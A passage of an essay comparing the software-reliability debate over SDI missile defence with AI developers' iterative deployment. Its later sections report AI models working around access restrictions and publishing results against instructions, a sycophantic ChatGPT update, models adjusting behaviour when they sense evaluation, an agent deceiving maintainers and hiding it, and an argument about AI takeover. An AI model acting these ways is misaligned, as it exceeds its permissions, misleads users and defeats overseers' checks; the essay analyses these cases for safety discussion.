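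McCarthy's argument works better against the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who had said that nobody had any prospect of writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. McCarthy's draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), dated a week after the letter, replied that no principle of computer science sets such a limit. That is a fair reply to Ralston, but Parnas's main claim was that nobody could know beforehand that the software was good enough. If the AT&T program did work when the company switched it on, this shows that a very large program can succeed the first time, but not that anyone had good grounds to be sure in advance that it would.

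The two techniques do not close this gap. As Parnas had argued, a proof does not help if the specification is wrong about the enemy. A simulated battle can have more warheads or more jamming than a real one, which is a good way to test whether the software meets its deadlines under a heavy load. But attacks also differ in kind, and software that copes with 30,000 simulated warheads might fail against 1,000 real ones if they travel with an unfamiliar type of decoy. The August draft was more cautious than the letter, and said that the possibilities of proof and simulation for such systems had "not been fully explored".

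### The comparison made for Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment compared SDI with both the telephone network and Safeguard. It listed characteristics that tend to make people trust large systems, and asked which of the three had them:

| Characteristic | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use, including misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Operating conditions that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
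| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that change little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understood well | Yes | Yes | No |

The office also considered whether each system had a simple design and a disciplined development process. For SDI it answered "unknown" to both, because nobody had designed the system yet.

The telephone network has every characteristic in the table. Its engineers could measure the traffic and had chosen most of the signals themselves. Each new switching system was a small change from the one before and drew on about a hundred years of experience. If a new system worked badly, the company could put the old one back while it repaired the new one. People who cheated the network usually wanted to use it, so they had no reason to destroy it.

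Safeguard was closer to SDI in purpose, but it is weak evidence because it was never used in battle. It did come from a long line of earlier defences, including the M-9 gun director of the Second World War, which eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. However, the V-1 attacks went on for months, so the defenders could learn from their failures, whereas SDI would have had about half an hour.

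The most direct evidence against McCarthy came from people who designed and maintained switching systems at Bell Laboratories, Buchsbaum's institution. In a letter to Congress, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, they wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it is first added to the network, despite rigorous tests. They said newly installed software had about one error per thousand lines, and that extensive testing and simulation could not discover these errors.

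At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would begin service with about 10,000 errors. Most of them might be minor, so the number alone does not prove that the program would fail catastrophically. The telephone network kept working while it took in equipment with errors at this rate, because engineers added the equipment gradually, watched how it handled real calls and corrected it. SDIO could have done the same with the parts of a missile defence that work in peacetime, such as communications and monitoring for launches, but not with the parts that would have to recognise decoys and assign weapons in a war.

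### The Space Shuttle's backup computer

The Space Shuttle is a better precedent for SDI than the telephone network in one respect, because its software had to fly a crew to orbit and back on its first mission. NASA could not practise a complete flight beforehand and depended heavily on simulation.

The Shuttle had four identical computers that ran the same program and voted on critical calculations. For design diversity, NASA added a fifth computer with a different program, which could take over if the other four failed.

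About 20 minutes before a scheduled launch in April 1981, the backup program failed to synchronize with the other four, and NASA postponed the flight. The Office of Technology Assessment called the failure a direct result of the attempt to make the software tolerate faults. The problem was in the connection between the programs, so each could have been sound by itself. Parnas cited the incident as an example of a wrong combination of events that can occur even after extensive testing.

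The Shuttle first flew on 12 April 1981, and its software brought the crew home. That success is good evidence for simulation when engineers understand the conditions in advance. A spacecraft has to cope with gravity and the atmosphere rather than an opponent, so a simulator that gets the physics right covers most of what the software will meet. The tests still missed a fault in how the computers started up together. NASA found it on the launch pad, where it had time to stop and investigate. SDIO could have looked for similar faults by starting up its satellites in peacetime drills, but a fault that appeared only in response to an enemy's new tactic would have stayed hidden until the war.

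## What became of the recommendations in missile defence

The United States never built the full defence that Parnas and the Eastport panel argued about, so nobody tested Parnas's prediction that its owners could never trust it, or the panel's prediction that a good architecture would make it trustworthy. Later events provide less direct evidence. Congress ordered its own review of the software, SDIO followed part of the panel's advice, and several countries built much smaller defences, some of which have been used in combat.

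### The study Congress ordered

In a spending law for the 1986 financial year, Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether SDI was feasible and could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology, and required the study to cover the software. The study's advisers included Parnas, Seitz, Garwin, Zraket and Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for developing Safeguard's software. The office alone was responsible for the conclusions, so they do not show that Parnas and Seitz had come to agree.

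The office delivered a classified version of its report in August 1987 and published an unclassified version in May 1988, after months of argument with the Department of Defense over what it could print. The department withheld three chapters on Soviet countermeasures and attacks on the defence itself. The public could therefore read the report's conclusion about the software but not its detailed analysis of what the enemy might do, which was important to Parnas's argument.

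The study found "a significant probability" that the defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The phrase meant a probability large enough to take seriously, and the study gave no number. The finding was based on experience with large programs, which had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. The defence software would also be unusually complex, control untried technology and have to meet changing requirements.

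That is an expert judgment, like the panel's forecast, and nobody could have calculated it. But the office looked for precedents and found no adequate ones. The United States had written software only for terminal defence. Adding the boost phase would bring in technology never used in battle, and adding midcourse would probably make the software more complex than any in existence.

The office also said the software might never pass even its peacetime tests, because fixing the faults found in one test might introduce new faults that made it fail the next.

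The study found no evidence that any programming method foreseeable in the near future would greatly improve dependability or could rule out a catastrophic failure at first use. The panel had also expected no breakthrough in methods and had relied on architecture instead, so the office's view of decentralization matters more to the dispute.

The office accepted that a design with less coordination might produce simpler and more dependable software, but said that nobody could measure the improvement. It also argued that battle managers that did not share tracks would each have to follow more objects and sort out more decoys. Its other doubt was that partial decentralization might save less work than it seemed to, because the procedures for reliably exchanging a little data are about as complicated as those for exchanging a lot. That is a fair point about communication, but the panel's design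 would still have spared programmers the job of keeping a worldwide file of tracks consistent. The office added that nobody had released the analysis behind the panel's 20 percent figure.

The Office of Technology Assessment left the final decision to politicians. A president and Congress might choose to trust software that had passed every available test, on the grounds that its purpose was deterrence. If deterrence succeeded, nobody would ever find out whether the software worked. The office thought that the risk might seem acceptable for a small first deployment but that the country would not want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a defence it had little confidence in.

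### How SDIO and its supporters answered

SDIO officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that the software problems would be manageable and adequate testing possible. They pointed out that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence without complete system tests. The office replied that even Aegis had not faced such strict requirements, and that Aegis's success was not yet fully established.

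SDIO also said that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet attack. If so, the software did not need to be as trustworthy as Parnas had assumed. But SDIO's plan ended with a phase intended to "eliminate the threat posed by nuclear ballistic missiles", which sounds much like the goal Parnas had in mind.

In May 1989 the Heritage Foundation defended the programme by accusing its critics, including the congressional study, of assuming that the software would be a single package running on a central computer. The accusation was unfair to the study, which had discussed decentralized designs and explained its doubts about them. Heritage had a better case when it objected that journalists had turned "a significant probability" of failure into a prediction that SDI would fail.

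Heritage's best evidence was Delta 180, an experiment of September 1986 in which SDIO tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision. Programmers wrote the software, about a million lines, in six months, and according to Heritage it "worked perfectly the first time it was used". The result is impressive and counts against the view that a large new program must fail at first use. However, SDIO had launched the target itself and knew what it would look like. Success against one cooperative target is weak evidence that such software would work against thousands of missiles whose owner wants it to fail.

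Heritage also argued that decentralization would make it easier to deploy a defence gradually, since engineers could add new sensors and weapons one kind at a time. SDIO was by then planning to do this.

### Deployment in phases

SDIO proposed three phases, each of which would add some protection and prepare for the next. The Office of Technology Assessment supplied the dates and called them very optimistic but arguably plausible.

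| Phase | Dates | Main weapons and sensors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1995–2000 | Hundreds of satellites with about ten small rockets each; thousands of ground-based interceptors | Make Soviet planners less sure of the result of an attack |
| Two | 2000–2010 | Thousands of satellites with faster rockets; better sensors for telling warheads from decoys | Prevent the destruction of many military targets |
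| Three | 2005–2015 | Lasers on the ground, with mirrors in orbit to direct their beams at missiles | Eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles |

The office estimated that the first phase might destroy from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them. Its software would be simpler than that of later phases because the satellites would not fire at warheads in midcourse and would rarely shoot at the same missile, even with little coordination. They would be so far apart that a missile within range of one would usually be out of range of the others. The panel had wanted this kind of loose coordination, but here it resulted from having few weapons and would have disappeared as SDIO added more.

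The ground-based interceptors needed much closer coordination. SDIO planned to use them for "adaptive preferential defence", working out during the battle which targets would take the fewest interceptors to save and defending only those. In its example, 1,000 interceptors that never miss face 2,000 warheads. One warhead is heading for each of 500 targets, and three for each of another 500.

- If the interceptors hit 1,000 warheads at random, each warhead has a 50 percent chance of getting through. Half of the first group of targets survive (250), and one in eight of the second group (about 62), for a total of about 312.
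- If the defence first spends 500 interceptors on the targets facing one warhead each, it saves all 500. The other 500 interceptors, used three at a time, save another 166, for a total of 666.

The tactic more than doubles the number of targets saved. But the software has to predict where every warhead will land, allocate the interceptors from a single overall picture, and recognise decoys. If each warhead comes with nine decoys that the sensors cannot distinguish from it, saving a target in the first group takes ten interceptors, and the same 1,000 interceptors save only 100 targets.

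SDIO was willing to commit to the first phase of deployment with a "partial understanding" of the next one and reasonable estimates that the later technology would be ready. But the office thought phased deployment could work only if the final architecture and performance requirements were clear before anyone started on the first phase's software. Otherwise programmers might write software that could not support the second phase.

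Building in phases lets engineers learn from each phase before they build the next. SDIO would have learned a good deal about launching satellites, keeping them running and updating their programs, but very little about battle unless there was a war. The Soviet Union would also have had years to study the first phase, and the office expected SDIO to need new capabilities soon just to maintain the original level of protection.

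### The National Test Bed and the research budget

SDIO took up much of the panel's advice on testing. In their February 1989 study, Youngblut and colleagues reported that SDIO was examining loosely coupled, decentralized architectures because these might reduce testing "to a manageable level". SDIO was also combining design, prototypes and simulation to evaluate requirements early. They warned that testing cannot make an unreliable program reliable, and that good development has to come first. They also found that the software testing research community was small and weak, although SDIO's contractors were already writing prototype software.

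SDIO organised the National Test Bed, its central simulation facility, in 1988. Adams's list of points on which the two sides agreed included the need for a dedicated test bed and the need to choose a specific architecture before developing the software. Engineers would use the test bed throughout the life of the defence, including after deployment.

The budget gives some idea of SDIO's priorities. By June 1987 it had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management. The Office of Technology Assessment sorted part of this money by the problem it was meant to solve:

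| Problem | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Simulating battles and improving simulators | 78.2 |
| Automating existing programming methods | 14.2 |
| Computer security | 10.3 |
| Communication networks | 7.8 |
| Proving programs correct | 4.6 |
| Tolerating faults in hardware and software | 3.1 |
| New methods of software engineering | 2.5 |

SDIO was therefore spending about 25 times as much on simulation as on fault tolerance. The figures leave out money from other agencies for joint projects, so the real imbalance may have been smaller, but the panel had asked for both. Simulation can find mistakes before a war, while fault tolerance keeps the defence working if any remain. The panel had conceded that some always would. The office expressed some concern about the small investment in the harder areas.

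### Brilliant Pebbles

By 1990 SDIO had replaced the first phase's rocket-carrying satellites with Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors that would orbit separately and destroy missiles by crashing into them. According to the Heritage Foundation, each would have its own cameras, radar and radio, and a computer as powerful as a Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer. Once a human commander had authorised the defence to fire, each interceptor could find and attack targets almost entirely by itself.

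The panel had wanted many small satellites, little coordination and plenty of computing power to keep the programs simple, and Brilliant Pebbles was meant to provide all three. It was less centralised than the panel's tree of battle groups and closer to the independent armed satellites that Lipton had proposed at Stanford. If jamming cut off a few interceptors, the thousands of others could carry on.

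However, the design neglected the panel's advice on diversity. The interceptors were supposed to be cheap, and the cheapest way to make thousands of them is to build one model and copy its program. A mistake in that program would be in every interceptor. The interceptors would also have depended on a common system for receiving permission to fire.

SDIO flew three tests of prototype hardware, all on small rockets that did not reach orbit. In the first, in August 1990, controllers lost contact with the prototype soon after launch. The second, in April 1991, achieved only some of its goals. In the third, in October 1992, the rocket failed within about a minute. None of the flights produced an interception. They showed that the hardware was not ready, but they could not test how thousands of interceptors would behave together, which was the question at issue in the software dispute.

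In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush changed SDI's goal from defending against a massive Soviet attack to defending against limited strikes, with about 1,000 space-based interceptors, called Brilliant Pebbles, as one layer of the defence. Later that year Congress gave priority to ground-based defences and left Brilliant Pebbles out of the first deployment. Many members wanted to keep the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which banned interceptors in space. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI Organization the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and ended the Brilliant Pebbles programme.

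The defence was therefore cancelled mainly because of its cost, the treaty and the disappearance of the enemy it was meant to stop. Doubts about the software may have made some members of Congress less willing to fund it, but the cancellation is not evidence that Parnas was right. A completed system would not have proved the panel right either if no war had ever tested it.

### Missile defences in tests and in war

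Smaller defences have seen real use, and their record supports both sides on different points.

The best-known software failure happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when a Patriot battery meant to defend the area around Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, never fired at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditors traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

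The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. Binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the clock was wrong by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky for the missile, found nothing and dropped the track.

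The Army expected Patriot batteries to move often and to run for only a few hours at a time. Israeli users noticed the drift two weeks before the attack. Programmers had written a correction by the time of the attack, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the next day.

This failure fits Parnas's account closely. A wrong assumption about how people would use the system turned a tiny error into a fatal one, and users found the error through experience. The Army could correct the other batteries before the next attack, but a defence against a single massive strike would have had no such chance. The failure was also local, as the panel would have expected, but any other battery that ran the same version of the software for 100 hours would have had the same error.

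The main American defence against long-range missiles is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has about 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. It is intended to stop a small attack, for example by North Korea. The system has hit its target in a little more than half of roughly 20 interception tests since 1999. The military planned these tests itself, usually with a single target. Several of the failures were mechanical. In one kind, for example, the part meant to hit the target did not separate from its rocket. The test record is a reason to doubt the interceptors, but it is fairly weak evidence about the software and no evidence about how the software would perform in a large attack.

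Israel provides the strongest evidence that such software can work. Its Iron Dome system has intercepted thousands of short-range rockets since 2011. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, including over 100 ballistic missiles. The Israeli military said that it and its allies stopped 99 percent of all the drones and missiles. Iran fired almost 200 ballistic missiles that October, and dozens got through.

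Critics who thought that computers could never coordinate a defence against a hundred missiles were wrong. But the Israeli systems earned their reputation through years of use and correction, as Parnas said ordinary software does. They also had a much easier task than SDI, because no nuclear explosions blinded their sensors and any missile that got through carried a conventional warhead. A defence that stopped 99 percent of the 30,000 nuclear warheads in the Fletcher team's largest hypothetical attack would still let about 300 through.

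### Golden Dome

The American plan closest to SDI today is Golden Dome, a layered defence of the whole country with sensors and interceptors in space. President Donald Trump presented it in May 2025. The Pentagon wants a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The first version has the modest purpose of deterring a limited attack by a rogue nation and a strike meant to kill American leaders, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*.

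The Golden Dome programme has begun with the software. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, has called the command-and-control architecture its "secret sauce". DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first two large tests, one of them at White Sands in New Mexico in June 2026, were designed to check software and new links between sensors and weapons. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the vice director, said the tests covered larger distances than any the military had done before.

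In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. DefenseScoop noted that details were hard to obtain. A pass is difficult to interpret without knowing how many targets the software handled, whether the testers had told its developers what to expect, and what result would have counted as a failure.

Some of the officials' reasons for confidence resemble those given in the 1980s. Gibson said that Guetlein's architecture was "absolutely based on disaggregation", which is close to the panel's argument for decentralizing. He also defended testing in steps, saying, "We want to learn where failure is so we can build to success". The next tests are supposed to be bigger and more complex, if Congress funds them.

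The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design, so it is hard to say how far it follows the panel's advice. Testing the software first does follow that advice. But Golden Dome has to connect existing weapons and sensors from several military services without disrupting the programmes that built them, which looks rather like the appliqué approach that the panel warned against. A consortium of nine companies is guiding the development of the command network. They may catch more mistakes than a single company would, but they provide design diversity only if they build different versions of the same function.

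Officials also expect to rely more on automation as an attack gets faster. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes Guetlein as saying that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. More automation is probably unavoidable, since nobody can approve thousands of shots one at a time. But years of peacetime operation with people making the decisions would be weak evidence about the automated mode the country would depend on in a large attack. Only exercises in that mode could provide better evidence, and unknown enemy tactics would limit them as they limited SDI's simulations. Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think its hardest problem, deciding which interceptor should take which target, gets too little attention.

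Military leaders see a key role for artificial intelligence in these decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. AI might help defenders respond to a fast attack and recognise decoys. But if it learned from simulated decoys, its performance against them would still not show how well it would work against real ones.

Most published outside criticism is about cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated a total of $1.2 trillion over 20 years, compared with Guetlein's figure of $185 billion. In November 2026 Senate appropriators asked for an independent cost estimate.

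Independent testing matters more for trust in the software, and the Eastport panel had wanted independent checks even of the simulators. Recent signs are worrying. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved against the Pentagon's independent testing office, partly because, according to unnamed sources, the office planned to oversee Golden Dome's tests.

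## Releasing AI in steps and learning from use

SDIO could have revised its software between versions, but only a war would have shown how well any version worked. AI companies can watch hundreds of millions of people use their products every week. Some of these companies argue that this experience makes each new system safer than it would otherwise be.

Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly powerful AI systems and using what developers learn from each to make the next one safer. Most large developers combine it with staged testing, in which a system must pass a series of checks before release. These may include automated tests, red teams and a trial with a small group of users. In iterative deployment, developers learn from the release itself, and some of what they learn comes from harm to real users.

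### How OpenAI's argument developed

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. OpenAI wrote that ideas which seem right in theory often play out strangely in practice, and it wanted to release weaker versions first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the reasoning in his Astral Codex Ten essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, writing that people can prepare better for very powerful AI if change is gradual and they have concrete systems to think about.

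OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive. If it arrives in a sudden leap, developers can only practise for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

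Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in steps, publishing four sizes over about nine months. Brundage's more important objection was that the new account set a burden of proof that favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hardest to get before anyone has used the model.

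By 2026 OpenAI was relying more on limited use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which at first only some OpenAI staff could use. The model sometimes worked around restrictions on its access, which tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt it.

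OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. This is a good example of the method working, although the company was judging its own repairs and several weeks is a short time.

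### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Lessons from one AI system apply best to the next if the two are not too different. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plans, assumes that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. It calls this assumption approximate continuity.

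They do not assume steady progress over time. If AI systems took over AI research, capabilities might grow enormously within months. That growth would still be continuous in their sense, because the research effort would have grown too.

Under this assumption, developers can test their safety methods on each system, find out which of their beliefs were wrong, and then prepare for the next few steps instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI. Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises, as long as they are rare, each is confined to a narrow ability, and no model goes from hopeless to reliable at a task in one jump.

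Shah and colleagues have fairly good evidence that broad averages of performance are predictable. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another study extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power and had errors of up to 20 points. Individual tasks are less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent in one step, and in the two they describe, that step was an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more.

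They admit that smooth measures can miss what people care about, which is often whether a model completes a task. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the plan in 0.6 percent of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes it in about 90 percent. If a developer released intermediate versions at 98, 99 and 99.5 percent, those versions would succeed in 13, 37 and 61 percent of attempts, and the danger would be visible well before the model reached 99.9 percent. Smooth progress therefore helps only if the developer takes small steps.

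Shah and colleagues warn that a large step in capability might also come from outside the company, if someone finds a new way to prompt or equip a released model. Many people would then have capabilities that had never passed a safety test.

Approximate continuity is also weaker than the continuity that Parnas said engineers rely on, which lets them predict how a beam will behave under loads they have not tested. Shah and colleagues make an assumption about a system's capabilities, which do not determine what it will do in a particular situation. A slightly more capable model might behave very differently when it has an opportunity that its predecessor could not have used.

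### Five premises

The case for relying on iterative deployment has five premises:

1. Failures show themselves when people use the system.
2. People can recover from those failures.
3. Each system's failures teach developers something about the next system.
4. Developers have time to make corrections before the next system arrives.
5. Developers will stop when the evidence says they should.

Iterative deployment can be useful even if some of these are false. But if any of them is false for a catastrophic kind of error, a good record of handling ordinary errors gives little reason for confidence.

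### The update that flattered its users

All five premises held reasonably well when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The update, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made the model GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

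Automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

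OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

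The speed is impressive, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people may have received bad advice in those five days. Restoring the old model did not undo any decisions they had made based on that advice.

Sycophancy was also a foreseeable problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models had a section against it. Parnas had argued that nobody could write a reliable specification for SDI, but OpenAI had a specification that covered this failure and did not check the update against it.

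Afterwards the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. It also considered an extra trial phase with volunteers. Most of these sensible changes improve testing before release. Showing developers which tests they should have run may be one of the main benefits of learning from use.

### Failures that stay hidden

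Ordinary use can reveal failures that are too rare for testers to find. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1 percent chance of including an example. A billion real conversations would include about 1,000 such conversations.

Somebody still has to notice the faults. Users noticed the flattery because it was in the answers they were reading, but it had gone undetected in the small trial because users liked the answers. A subtle error in a long computer program, or biased advice that each user sees only once, could go unnoticed for much longer.

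A system that recognises when people are watching creates a harder problem. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models pursue the goals their developers intend, discussed this in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said that AI systems can become aware of tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Real use helps because it is not a test, but if a system behaves well only where it expects monitoring, developers will mostly collect records of good behaviour.

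Christiano also described an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude deceived the people who maintained a piece of software and tried to hide what it had done. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the incident. The incident partly supports the first premise, since people discovered the deception, but it also weakens the premise because nobody can count the deceptions that went undetected.

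### Recovering from failures and learning from them

Learning from the use of OpenAI's models has so far been fairly safe, partly because the models were weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, acknowledged that the models' limitations had until then given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company expected systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm to arrive soon. A long record of recoverable failures by weak models is therefore poor evidence that we could recover from the failures of stronger ones.

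Some failures are already hard to reverse. When OpenAI's long-running model published a research result outside the company against instructions, staff quickly withdrew it, but other researchers had already seen and used it. That did no great harm, but publishing something dangerous would have. If a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can never recall the copies.

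Shah and colleagues accept that the method has a limit. They write that severe risks need a very different approach from most others, because developers cannot wait for them to happen before deciding what to do. OpenAI likewise expects that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. It says it might then test them in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the AI has developed but not the AI itself.

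Lessons also do not always transfer to the next system. When OpenAI's earlier models ran into restrictions, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The long-running model kept trying, so anyone who had concluded from the earlier models that restrictions worked would have been wrong about it. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Even so, the company found that improving the model's results on tests built from the incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. Lessons seem to transfer better between versions of the same system than to a system with a new kind of ability.

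### Time to make corrections

OpenAI took about five days to find and reverse a bad update. That was quick enough because its next model was not about to be drastically more powerful.

That might change if AI systems do most AI research. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Christiano wrote that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Nine years of progress in six months would be about 18 times the earlier average speed. At that rate, algorithms would advance as much during a five-day correction as they used to in three months, and as much during a two-month correction as they used to in three years.

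That autumn, there was some evidence that full automation had not arrived. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level research planning. But they already handled much of the troubleshooting for the company's researchers, who were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

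Shah and colleagues respond to the speed problem by arguing that AI must speed up safety research as well. OpenAI expects the same, and its *Built for broad benefit* says the company will need AIs "to iterate alongside us" to make enough progress. This could work for tasks such as writing tests and searching through records. It works less well if the developers do not yet know whether they can trust the AI doing the safety research.

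Some evidence also takes time to collect, however fast researchers think. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone do dangerous biological work. When it announced a new safety policy, the company said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish (Anthropic, 2026).

### Whether a developer will stop

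Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known promise to stop. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

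Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that the highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

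Competition was also a factor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to publish safety goals and grade itself on them, though it does not treat these goals as hard commitments. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. By the end of May it had issued three more versions of the policy.

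Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

That conclusion goes too far. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards in May 2025 under the old policy, and it said it had taken the cautious course when its tests were ambiguous. It also did not ignore a clear signal to pause, since it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update and paused its long-running model.

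But OpenAI gave up little in those pauses. It could give users an older version of GPT-4o, and only its own staff lost access to the long-running model. A company that paused development of stronger models might lose its position in the market. Anthropic's decision is strong evidence that a company may withdraw a promise to stop as keeping it requires more sacrifice. The ambiguity of Anthropic's tests is an even more serious problem, because a developer that sincerely wants to stop when necessary may not be able to tell when that is.

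An outside body might be better placed to order a pause. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, quoted in the comments on Christiano's statement, confirms that the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release. Another commenter pointed out that most of the risk may come from training a model and using it inside the company, before any release. OpenAI has said it wants an international organisation that would let the world slow frontier AI development together when necessary. Companies would find it easier to stop if their competitors had to stop too, but no such organisation exists yet.

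### The first try that matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most serious objection to learning by trial and error in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, developers will for the first time build an AI system that could take control from humanity if it tried.
2. All their earlier experience will come from systems that could not.
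3. Having that power changes the situation, so good behaviour without it does not show what a system will do with it.
4. If the system does take control, nobody will be able to correct the mistake and try again.

The developers' methods would therefore have to work the first time. Releasing systems in small steps does not remove this problem, because one step must be the first to cross the line.

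The calculation about simulated battles applies here too. Billions of ordinary conversations can show that failures are very rare in familiar conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the decisive situation will differ in a way that matters, and whether the system will then fail. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect argue that both are nearly certain.

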